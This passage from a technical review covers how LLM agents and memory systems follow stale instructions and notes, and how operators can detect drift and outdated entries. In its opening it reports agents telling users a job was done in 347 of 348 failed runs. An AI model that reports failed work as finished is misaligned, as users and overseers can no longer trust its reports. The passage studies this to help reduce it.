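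Six models succeeded in only 26–49% of these second tasks, depending on the kind of change, and did far worse than agents without the earlier experience. The 49% was for cases in which the prompt included the tool's current definition, with the new name in it. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the job was done. In 94 of the 97 runs where the agent made the outdated call and then looked at what the service had stored, it corrected the mistake. In both studies, reading evidence of failure protected the agents.

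### Warning the model in a sentence

If a model follows a stale file over the code because the file is an instruction, another instruction might reverse that priority. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which the agent reads in every project. They used it to tell the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

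The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting working modules, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the sentence, so the maintainers would also learn which lines to correct.

Other warnings have been much less effective. Poikarayil and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B which statement to prefer, and it still chose the obsolete one more than half the time. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the system prompt (the standing text before the conversation) to check the documentation lowered it to 29%, because agents followed the instruction on the first task but not on the second. Placing the same instruction next to the request raised success to 99% when the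 documentation contained the answer, but success was only 25% when it didn't. Telling agents to read back the stored result worked in both situations, with 91% and 69% success, but required more than twice the usual number of model calls.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found in *The Memory Trust Gap* that a rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect on small Qwen3 models and sometimes made them rely more on a stale note. Such an increase is unsurprising when the stale note has the later date, because the rule may then favor it.

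Unlike these, the sentence in Xu and Wu's study states which of two sources takes precedence, without requiring the agent to look anything up. It was also tested on much stronger models than the small Qwen models. No study has varied these two factors separately.

The sentence also works only if the code is more current than the file, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team decides to move from print to logging, it might write the new rule into the file first and convert the old modules over several months. During those months, agents following the sentence would keep adding print calls. The team should suspend the sentence or limit it to conventions that aren't changing.

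### Do stronger models resist better?

Larger models are generally better at choosing between two conflicting facts. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models the raw evidence for a question, a correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated conclusion. With 32 copies, the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights) gave the outdated answer 45% and 51% of the time. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights gave it at most 3% of the time.

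When the prompt contained only the raw evidence and the stale conclusion, the four models tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, followed the stale conclusion in 69–97% of cases, although they could have worked out the correct one from the evidence. Evidently, when the larger models were given both conclusions, they compared them with each other and did not check either against the evidence. This is worrying for operators because a stale entry usually has no corrected version beside it, since anyone who had written one would probably have removed the old entry.

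A misleading date can also affect larger models more than smaller ones. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, the 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain stale note over a current calendar entry. At the setting that made the note look most current, the same model followed the note every time, compared with 63% for the smallest model. The larger models read dates more accurately, so they gave a wrong date more weight. An entry can get a misleading date by accident, for instance if software stamps it with the current date whenever someone reformats it.

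Frontier models handle simple updates well. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly after 256 changes to one variable, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32. But on logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-build operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for only 9 of 40 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 18, and a length limit cut off nine of its other answers. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the current state. Following thousands of dependent changes is harder than ignoring one old hotel limit, and newer models may do better, but an operator can avoid the problem by storing the current state instead of its history.

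Someone still has to keep that state current, and a strong model does not do so reliably. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer questions about facts that changed during a conversation. It was right 92% of the time when it could see the conversation and 77% when it had to rely on its own short notes. The drop was mostly due to notes that had lost the update.

There is little sign that stronger models follow stale instructions less often. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 93.9% of its choices. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, some bug reports on the procedure gave the broken function's name. Given these reports, Haiku searched for the function by name and entered the stale folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet, the stronger model, searched the stale folder in 12 of 20, although the report also gave the function's current location.

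## Detecting drift from inputs and errors

When a model uses an outdated entry, its output seldom reveals the problem, so the operator has to detect the change some other way. Statisticians have long built drift detectors for classifiers. Some detectors compare recent inputs with older ones, and others count mistakes. Both kinds can monitor a prompted system without access to the model's weights. Comparing inputs requires only a log of requests, while counting mistakes also requires a record of which answers were right.

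### Comparing recent inputs with older ones

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two samples of a numerical measurement. For every value x, it takes the share of reference cases at or below x, F_ref(x), and the same share among recent cases, F_new(x). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.

Suppose 60% of hotel bills were €120 or less in a reference month, but only 45% are this month. If that is the widest gap at any amount, D is 0.15. The test raises an alarm when D is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With n cases in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 100 bills a month the limit is 0.19, so a gap of 0.15 raises no alarm. For 500 bills it is 0.086, so the same gap raises one.

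With 100,000 bills a month, the limit drops to 0.006. The test then detects shifts of less than one percentage point, which are real but far too small to make an expense rule wrong.

Monitoring many columns adds false alarms. Fourteen independent columns, each tested at the 5% level, give a 51% chance of at least one false alarm per check. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes each test less sensitive.

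Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that did not drift. The population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day brought 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records and on fewer than two with 200. The index sorts values into ten bins and compares each bin's share of the records with its share in the reference data. With 50 records, a bin holds only about five, so chance moves the shares a lot. Singh's results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test are harder to trust. Singh reports less than one false alarm in 30 days, when a 5% test on a single column should give 1.5, and the results are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction.

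Real data are noisier than the data in Singh's simulation. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test column by column on five real datasets, including weather and electricity records. The test detected drift in every new window of data, so it was useless as a signal to retrain. Many such changes are harmless. If the typical hotel bill falls from €100 to €80, the inputs have changed, but a €150 limit gives the right decision as often as before.

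Input tests also miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the rise in the hotel limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this kind of drift and found that none of its label-free measures changed in any window.

Signals from the model itself do not help either, because a fixed model's confidence and the disagreement between two fixed models depend only on the inputs. Fraudsters can exploit this limitation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attacks that change the pattern of fraud while keeping the overall distribution of inputs the same.

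### Counting mistakes

The best-known error test is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It needs a label for each case, showing whether the system's answer was right. After i cases with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √(p(1 − p) / i).

The detector stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and an alarm when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

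Suppose the expense checker has made 50 mistakes in its first 1,000 claims, and p + s has never been lower. Then p is 0.05 and s is about 0.0069, which puts the warning line at about 0.064 and the alarm line at about 0.071. A policy change then raises the error rate on new claims to 20%. The running rate climbs slowly because the first 1,000 claims still count towards it. After about 100 more claims, roughly 20 of them wrong, p + s crosses the alarm line.

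A longer record of low error before the change delays the alarm. If the change had come after 10,000 claims at a 5% error rate, the detector would have needed about 300 new claims to raise the alarm, and after 100,000 it would have needed more than 900.

When the error rate reaches the alarm line, DDM retrains the classifier on only the cases since the warning, which marks the probable start of the change. If the error rate falls back before reaching that line, DDM discards the warning as false. Gama and colleagues tested this on an artificial data stream whose classification rule changed twice. A decision tree ended with a 1.6% error rate with DDM and 26.5% without it. On Australian electricity prices, a tree trained on the data that DDM selected had a 10.4% error rate on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. In a prompted system, the cases since the warning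 would be a sensible place to look for evidence of what to revise.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which adjusts how much history it keeps so that users don't have to guess. It stores a window of recent results, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and compares the averages of an older and a newer part at many possible split points. If two averages differ by more than a statistical bound allows, ADWIN drops the older part. The bound is looser when either part is short, so a few mistakes don't normally shorten the window. The window grows while the error rate is steady, which lets ADWIN detect smaller changes, and shrinks to the recent cases after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms or misses changes.

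DDM has no such guarantee, and the evidence on its false alarms is mixed. Gama and colleagues saw none on a census dataset that should not drift. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found that DDM raised an alarm in 80% of runs on artificial streams without drift, and no setting Oda tried eliminated the false alarms. One likely reason is that DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest rate so far, which is partly due to chance, and repeats the comparison after every case. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms in the same tests but missed 60% of the subtler changes.

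### Late labels and mistaken diagnoses

Error tests cannot detect a change until the labels arrive. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, a detector that had needed 1,300 cases to find a change in the answers needed 2,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it needed 3,300. A spam filter gets many of its labels within hours, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Where labels are expensive, an operator can label only some of the cases. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, describes a method that runs an error test on only the labelled cases and labels a larger share once the test detects drift. Labelling fewer cases means drift takes longer to detect. If a clerk checks one expense claim in ten, 1,000 claims must arrive to yield the 100 labelled claims that DDM needed in the example. The clerk should also pick some claims at random, to avoid selective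 feedback.

Even when labels arrive quickly, a rise in errors does not show that any correct answer has changed. The system may simply be getting more cases of a kind it always handled badly. In one of Oda's experiments, the inputs changed but the labelling rule stayed the same. Retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. For stored text, the equivalent mistake would be to rewrite a rule that is still right instead of adding one for the new cases.

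Oda's own detector separates the two situations by comparing a reference window with a recent one. One classifier tries to guess from the input alone which window a case came from. If it succeeds, the inputs have changed. A second classifier also sees the correct answer. If the answer helps it guess better, the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In symbols, with Z for the window and I for mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another),

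I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

The last term is zero when only the inputs have shifted. If the two windows share almost no inputs, the detector reports that it cannot compare them, because nobody can check whether old cases would still get the same answers when no such cases arrive.

The method raised no false alarms in 40 runs on artificial streams, detected every drift and identified its type correctly, though it took 500 to 1,650 cases to do so. These streams had only a few simple columns. Classification would be much harder with free text, such as customers' messages, which Oda did not test. The second classifier also needs labels, so the method still has to wait for them.

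### Asking a language model whether a change matters

CALM, the retraining system by Devireddy and Huang, uses a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to decide which changes matter. When a measurement falls well outside the range predicted by the forecaster, TimesFM, CALM gives the language model the actual and predicted values, the measurements before and after, and the mean and standard deviation for each side. If too few later measurements exist, CALM waits for more before querying the model. The model returns KEEP for a lasting shift or REMOVE for a passing event, with its reasons and a confidence score.

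In one example, a server's processor use jumps from about 30% to 95% and then settles near 60%. The language model outputs KEEP because the level did not return to 30%. CALM fine-tunes the forecaster on the KEEP points once they form a continuous stretch, and replaces each REMOVE point with the forecaster's prediction.

Devireddy and Huang tested CALM on 33 datasets from TSB-UAD, a public collection of measurements with labelled anomalies. The first 80% of each dataset served as the live stream and the rest as the test. They scored the forecaster by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of normal and abnormal points. Scores rose on most datasets, at best from 0.499 to 0.851, but fell at worst from 0.923 to 0.691. Devireddy and Huang say that losses often occurred where the original forecaster was already very good, but this was true of only two of the ten largest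 losses. In the other eight, the forecaster had started at 0.61 or below.

The experiment does not show how much the language model contributed. Devireddy and Huang compared CALM with a forecaster that never changed, but did not try fine-tuning on every flagged point or replacing the language model with a simple test. In the processor example, the prompt already contains the means before and after the jump (30.15 and 60.88), so a one-line comparison of them would have given the same result.

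CALM depends on those verdicts being right, and Devireddy and Huang acknowledge that they can vary with the wording of the prompt. A wrong REMOVE overwrites evidence of drift with the old forecast. A correct KEEP can also do damage, because the verdict is about whether a shift will last, and a lasting shift may be a fault. If a runaway program holds the processor at 60%, CALM will train the forecaster to predict 60% as normal. A newer model than Gemini 1.5 Flash would probably judge better, but it would still need information about what the server was supposed to be doing.

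After the verdict, CALM changes the forecaster's weights, so only its detection step is relevant to stored text. An operator could use that step to decide whether an unusual week of expense claims calls for a review of the rules. Because the language model receives only the measurements, it would be no better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at detecting a new hotel limit that left the claims unchanged.

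### When adaptation hides the drift

Error tests work only if errors last long enough to be counted. In October 2026, Minato, Popineau and colleagues showed in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that a classifier that adapts quickly can correct itself before a detector has counted enough errors to report drift. They used adaptive random forests, which are groups of decision trees that vote on each answer. The trees learn from every labelled case, and the forest replaces a tree when that tree's own copy of ADWIN reports drift. A separate detector monitored the errors of the whole forest.

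Several of their experiments used a detector that adds up excess errors. With e equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, p₀ the normal error rate and δ a small tolerance, its score after each case is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ),

and it raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. Take a threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.01 and a drift that raises the error rate by 33 percentage points. S grows by about 0.32 per case, so the alarm needs about 156 cases. If the forest recovers sooner, S sinks back towards zero and no alarm comes. In 100 runs with these settings, the detector found none of the drifts. When Minato and colleagues stopped the forest from replacing trees, it found 49. The surviving trees' ordinary learning was enough to hide the rest.

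A larger drift can be harder to detect because the forest adapts to it faster. At a threshold of 25, the detector missed 8% of drifts that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points.

The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of this detector, was run on 1,080 simulated financial series. It detected 932 drifts when it monitored a single tree without drift-triggered replacement, but none when it monitored an adaptive forest. ADWIN detected 1,063 with the forest, provided it checked after every case. Minato and colleagues argue that DDM should fail as Page-Hinkley did because it also accumulates evidence, but they did not test it because its default settings gave too many false alarms.

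On noisier real data, the problem reversed. The forest kept replacing trees unnecessarily, and each untrained replacement caused a burst of mistakes. Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms for one drift with the forest, compared with seven with the single tree.

Hidden drift is not necessarily harmful. After the largest simulated change, the adaptive forest recovered to about 98.5% accuracy, while a forest that could not adapt stayed near 74.5%. However, people who rely on the alarm to learn that something has changed will miss hidden drift.

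A system that edits its own prompt might hide drift in the same way, though this is an inference, since Minato and colleagues studied only tree classifiers. A playbook editor that reacts to each mistake could adapt faster than a forest, because one sentence can correct a whole class of answers. If the hotel limit changes and the editor adds a line after the third complaint, a detector that needs 100 labelled claims will miss the change. The repair may also be partial. The editor might add "claims from the Paris office may go up to €200", which would stop the complaints from Paris but leave the outdated €150 limit in the prompt for everyone else.

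Unlike a forest, a playbook leaves a readable record of its edits. An operator could count them and treat a sudden cluster on one topic as a sign of drift. A gate that delays edits would also give the detector more time, but it would allow more wrong answers in the meantime.

### From an alarm to a stale entry

DDM and ADWIN each monitor a single number, so their alarms do not show which entry is stale. A stale entry that applies to few cases may not trigger an alarm.

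The expense checker described earlier made 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 claims depend on the hotel limit, and the limit becomes stale, so that 20 of those 40 decisions are now wrong instead of two. Total mistakes rise from 50 to 68 per 1,000 claims. On average, the running error rate then levels off near 6.8%, below DDM's alarm line of 7.1%, so DDM never raises an alarm. For the hotel rule alone, 20 mistakes in 40 claims would be almost impossible by chance if its true error rate were still 5%.

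Some older rule-learning programs keep a separate record for each rule. *TSK-Streams* (2019) describes one that runs ADWIN on each rule's errors, using only the cases that the rule covers. *Large-Scale Learning from Data Streams with Apache SAMOA* (2018) describes AMRules, which does the same with a Page-Hinkley test and removes a rule when its test raises an alarm.

Counting by group works even when nobody knows which rule produced an answer. DriftInspector, the method of Giobergia and de Alfaro, tracks every combination of attributes that is common enough in the training data, such as hotel claims from one office. For each group it counts a correct and b wrong answers in a reference window and again in a recent one. It estimates the accuracy in each window as μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), with variance

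ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / ((a + b + 2)² (a + b + 3)),

and measures the change by

t = |μ_ref − μ_new| / √(ν_ref + ν_new).

Correct answers on the 40 hotel claims fall from 38 to 20, which gives a t of about 5.0. Across all 1,000 claims they fall from 950 to 932, which gives a t of only 1.7. A value above 2 arises by chance roughly one time in twenty, so only the drop in hotel claims would stand out from noise. With 200 groups, though, about ten would exceed 2 by chance, so the operator needs a stricter limit, perhaps 3.5 or 4.

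Panda and colleagues look for the input features behind a drift by measuring how much each one helps the classifier before and after the change. Their method reports the features whose contribution has shifted. They tested it on messages that readers had marked as interesting or not, where the readers' interest moved from space to medicine, and it picked out words about both topics. An operator could search the stored entries for such words to get a short list of those that may be outdated.

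Per-rule counts take some extra work in a prompted system. A conventional rule has explicit conditions, so a program can check which cases it covers. If a prompted system retrieves a few entries for each request, its operator can log them and count the mistakes made with each. If every prompt contains the whole playbook, the log can't link a mistake to a particular entry. The operator then has to group the requests by subject, or ask the model which entry it used and accept that the answer may be wrong.

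Entries that always appear in the same prompts will also have identical error counts. If this happens with the hotel limit and an old example of a hotel claim, the operator can separate their effects by rerunning a few dozen labelled claims, once without the limit and once without the example, to see which omission reduces the mistakes.

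## Detecting stale entries from contradictions and changed sources

An operator can also find stale entries by reading them. If the hotel limit is €150 in one entry and €200 in a later one, comparing the two shows which is out of date, possibly before anyone has made a wrong decision. An alarm based on error counts does not identify the stale entry.

### Explicit contradictions

Two entries contradict each other explicitly when they give different values for the same property of the same thing. A program can find such pairs by turning each entry into a subject, a relation and a value (company, hotel limit, €150) and looking for entries with the same subject and relation but different values. If the newest entry always takes precedence, the program can also tell which one is stale.

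Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, tested this approach without a language model, using lists of numbered statements like those in the experiments by Poikarayil and colleagues. Their program recognised 34 relations using fixed sentence patterns, kept the highest-numbered statement for each subject and relation, and linked statements when a question required several. It answered 80.25% of 800 questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole list, answered 75.0%. The program scored 94% on questions that needed one statement and 66.5% on those that needed several.

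Some of the program's errors come from the benchmark. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto. Under the benchmark's own rule, the newer statement overrides the older one, but the answer key lists New Delhi. In 67 of the program's 158 failures, the expected answer depended on a statement that a later one had replaced.

The program did well partly because the statements follow templates, so it could parse 98.6% of the statements in lists that were not used to develop it. An operator's notes are less regular. "Rooms up to €150 are fine" and "managers only need to see hotel bills over €200" conflict but share almost no words. "Paris hotels may cost €200" seems to contradict the general limit but may only be an exception to it.

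Software that gives agents a long-term memory usually has a language model compare new statements with stored memories. Mem0 and LangMem, two such packages, retrieve the memories that resemble a new statement and ask a model whether to add an entry or update an existing one. Murshed found that with a smaller model, Mem0's update changed a memory's label but left the stale text in place, whereas with a larger model it rewrote the text. Operators should therefore check the stored text after an update, not only the log entry reporting it.

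### Implicit conflict and the STALE benchmark

New information often makes an entry stale without directly contradicting it. For example, a user might tell an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mention breaking a leg at basketball and ask how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bicycle commute.

*STALE*, a benchmark released in May 2026 (Chao, Bai and colleagues), defines an implicit conflict as a case where a new observation makes an earlier belief invalid, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and no later message explicitly denies, corrects or withdraws that belief.

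They distinguish two types of conflict. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute invalidates a belief about another, as when a broken leg affects a user's commute. An expense checker would face a Type II conflict if a new entry recorded that all the Leeds staff now work in Manchester while an old one still contained the instruction to send doubtful claims to the Leeds office.

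The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote the pairs of conflicting messages, and people reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled with unrelated conversations. Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. For the cyclist, they would be:

- *State resolution*: does the user still commute by bicycle?
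- *Premise resistance*: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
- *Implicit policy adaptation*: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The best model in the original tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. The benchmark's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, posted by icedreamc, adds a result for Claude Opus 4.6. Each pair of figures in the table lists Type I first, then Type II.

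| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem (memory software) | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
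| CUPMEM (prototype) | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The state resolution column is the most relevant to detection because it shows whether a system can tell that an entry is stale when asked about that entry. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually could, but it did far worse when the question assumed the old state was still true. An operator who wants a model to check stored entries should therefore ask directly whether each one still holds.

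Some of the benchmark's expected answers are open to dispute. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has moved away, but the user could also be on a long trip. A careful model might reasonably ask instead of dropping the entry, so a perfect score is not necessarily the right goal. Similarly, a broken leg heals, which is a reason to suspend the entry about cycling instead of deleting it.

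### Why memory software misses implicit conflicts

Chao and colleagues examined where detection failed in LightMem, the best of the existing memory packages they tested. When the new message arrived, LightMem retrieved three stored entries to compare with it, and these included the old entry in 60.5% of cases. It then identified only 3.3% of those retrieved old entries as needing an update.

Their prototype, CUPMEM, changes both how memories are updated and how they are used to answer questions. It files each memory under a topic and a narrower slot, such as health or commute. When a new conversation arrives, it extracts possible changes and collects three groups of old memories: those in the same slots, those in slots the change might affect, and the closest matches from the whole store. A language model then keeps each memory, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown.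 When a question arrives, CUPMEM answers only from memories still marked as active and rejects any premise that depends on a stale memory.

CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own. It recognised about 90% of the changes but adapted its plans in only 32% of Type I and 43% of Type II cases. The weak model seems to explain much of the gap between recognising changes and adapting to them. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMEM with the newer Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II cases, and it adapted its plans in 75% of them. The two tests used different set-ups, so the comparison is approximate.

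CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case in that test. TRACE, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, used half a million but scored 58.9% overall, against CUPMEM's 80.6%. TRACE checks stored entries when an agent returns to a team that has carried on working without it. One model call looks broadly for later events that might undermine an entry, and another examines each suspected pair of entry and event, so the compute-intensive judgement is used only for plausible conflicts.

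In a larger Type II test with Gemini 3 Flash, TRACE scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best alternative. It brought no consistent gain on another benchmark, where the updates were explicit about what they replaced. The simple comparison described earlier is probably enough for an operator whose entries change only through explicit replacements.

### Checking answers, and the cost of false alarms

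A stale entry can also be caught when the system uses it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had Claude Sonnet 5 answer the STALE questions from retrieved parts of the history. It scored 39.5%, partly because the search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios. A search can miss an update because, for example, a remark about a new lease may share no words with the question or the old address.

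They then added a check on each draft answer. The obvious way is to list the claims in the draft and compare each one with the stored memories. GPT-5.5 found the stale premise this way for 88% of the state resolution questions and all of the premise resistance questions, but for only 38% of the open-ended ones, because an answer can depend on a premise without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas in Seattle can depend on the user living there.

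Sun and He therefore also had their system work in the opposite direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and checking whether the draft fits each new value. The complete method, which rewrites answers that fail the check, scored 73.6%. Most of the improvement came from an earlier version of the check, which had already reached 68.6%.

Ordinary code checks part of the model's work by confirming that the quoted evidence appears in the stored history and that the new statement is later than the old one. In a test with deliberately faulty proposals, this code rejected all 900 that had wrong dates, missing quotations or broken reasoning paths. But it accepted all 290 in which the quotations and dates were right and the new statement did not replace the old one, so deciding whether two statements conflict still takes judgement.

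That judgement produces false alarms. On cases built to measure them, the earlier version wrongly marked valid information as stale 5–58% of the time, depending on the kind of case. The later version reduced this to 0–5% while still detecting 87.5% of the real changes.

Even a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a valid entry is high when most entries are valid. If these rates apply to each entry, the check would find two or three of the three stale entries among the operator's 200, but it would also wrongly flag about ten of the 197 good ones. Only about one flag in five would be right. A person could reasonably review the dozen or so flagged entries, but deleting them all automatically would do more harm than good.

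### Following a change to what depends on it

In a Type II conflict, the system must infer that one fact depends on another. The task should be much easier if the dependency is written down. *MEME* (2026) tested this with conversations in which a user states a rule, such as switching to the fictitious medication Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure, and later reports the condition. The system must then identify which medication the user takes.

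Six memory systems answered 3% of such questions correctly on average. When the change had made the old answer unreliable and no rule supplied a new one, they recognised the uncertainty 2% of the time. Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change. All six used GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, which did no better when given the entire conversation.

The best result came from giving Claude Opus 4.7 a plain text file to maintain. When the change arrived, the model often worked out the consequence and wrote the new value into the file, so it could answer the later question without inference. This closed only part of the gap and cost about 23 times as much as the same set-up with the older model.

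Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, make the dependencies explicit. They store memories as a graph, in which an arrow from one entry to another shows that the first supports the second or that a decision used it. All entries start as active. When new evidence arrives, the method works as follows:

1. A language model compares the evidence with up to six related entries and labels each relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or a duplicate.
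2. Fixed rules check these labels, and PACMI marks any entry that the evidence directly replaces as *superseded*.
3. The program follows the arrows from that entry. It marks an entry that the old one supported as *needs verification*, and a decision that used such an entry as *historical only*.
4. If several paths reach the same entry, the status furthest from active wins. Entries that no path reaches stay active.

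In one example, an agent has noted that Hotel X is available, concluded that it suits a trip and decided to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on January 10. PACMI marks the availability note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical. A similar note that doesn't depend on the hotel's availability stays active, although a similarity search might have flagged it too.

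The idea predates language models. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed. PACMI differs mainly in that a language model decides whether new evidence replaces an old entry, and in that it uses four statuses instead of Doyle's two.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. When it did not follow the arrows, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99% to 83%.

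The small effect may be due to the size of the test. Each case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the answering model usually received the new evidence with the affected entries and could work out the consequences itself. Following the arrows might matter more with hundreds of entries, but nobody has tested PACMI at that scale.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark supplied the dependencies. Every case had the same chain of two, already labelled, so PACMI never had to discover one from ordinary text. The results therefore show what an operator could do with a correct dependency graph, but not whether a model could build one or how much damage a missing dependency would cause.

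Operators can avoid part of this problem by recording what each entry depends on when they write it. When a clerk adds an example of a €170 hotel bill that needed approval, they can note in a few seconds that it depends on the hotel limit. When the limit changes, the software can list every example that needs review.

### Watching the source of an entry

Many entries describe something outside the store, such as a program, a price list or a regulation. A change in that source is an early sign that the entry may be stale.

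*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a multiplayer game of about 108,000 lines of code with Claude Code. Agents worked from 34 documents that each described one part of the game, and this setup failed mainly when the documents were out of date. At least twice, outdated documents led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document on combat still referred to old data fields after the game had begun calculating those values in a new way, so the agent connected the damage calculation to the old fields. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake.

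Vasilopoulos built a detector that reads recent commits (saved changes to the code) at the start of each session. It uses a table that links each part of the game to its source files. If files for the combat system have changed but the combat document has not, the detector adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The detector compares only which files changed, so it takes little computation but can't determine whether a change made the document wrong. Renaming a variable could trigger a needless warning, and correcting a typo in an outdated document could make it look current. The linking table also needs maintenance, because the detector misses changes to any new source file that isn't added to it. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many warnings were useful. The project had a single developer, who still spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current.

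### Comparing two versions of a rule

If the source is a rule, comparing its old and new versions can show exactly which past decisions are affected. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) uses this comparison to update the labelled records that a classifier learns from.

Suppose a bank flags payments that are above 5,000 or come from abroad, and then lowers the threshold to 3,000. Only domestic payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000 need a new label. Foreign payments were already flagged whatever their amount, and all other domestic payments keep their old labels.

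Lamaakal's system generalises this reasoning. It represents both versions of the rule as graphs of conditions and lists the differences. It also stores which conditions determined each record's label, known as the record's provenance. A record doesn't need rechecking if an unchanged condition settles the result regardless of the changed one. This happens when an unchanged condition is true in an "or" rule or false in an "and" rule. The system applies the new rule to the remaining records and asks people to label any it can't decide.

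To test the system, Lamaakal built RuleShift-Bench from four datasets, covering payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers. Across five kinds of rule change, the system on average rechecked 14.7% of the records and found 94.6% of those whose labels had changed. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining the classifier. The classifier's F1 was 90.2%, against 90.7% after full retraining.

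Not all of that time saving would carry over to a prompted system, because only the selection of records applies to stored text. Lamaakal's system also updates the classifier's parameters instead of rebuilding it. When Lamaakal selected the same records but retrained the classifier from scratch, an update took 515 seconds.

The missed records are also puzzling, because Lamaakal proves that skipping a record is safe when the rule is exact and its provenance is complete. The system should therefore have found every changed label. When Lamaakal turned off the test for skipping records, the system found 98.4% of them, so in practice the test must have excluded some records that had changed. An operator using this approach should also recheck a random sample of the skipped records.

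Still, knowing what changed was a large advantage. A competing system retrained only after ADWIN detected a rise in errors. It reprocessed 28.4% of the records, almost twice as many, but covered only 66% of the changed labels.

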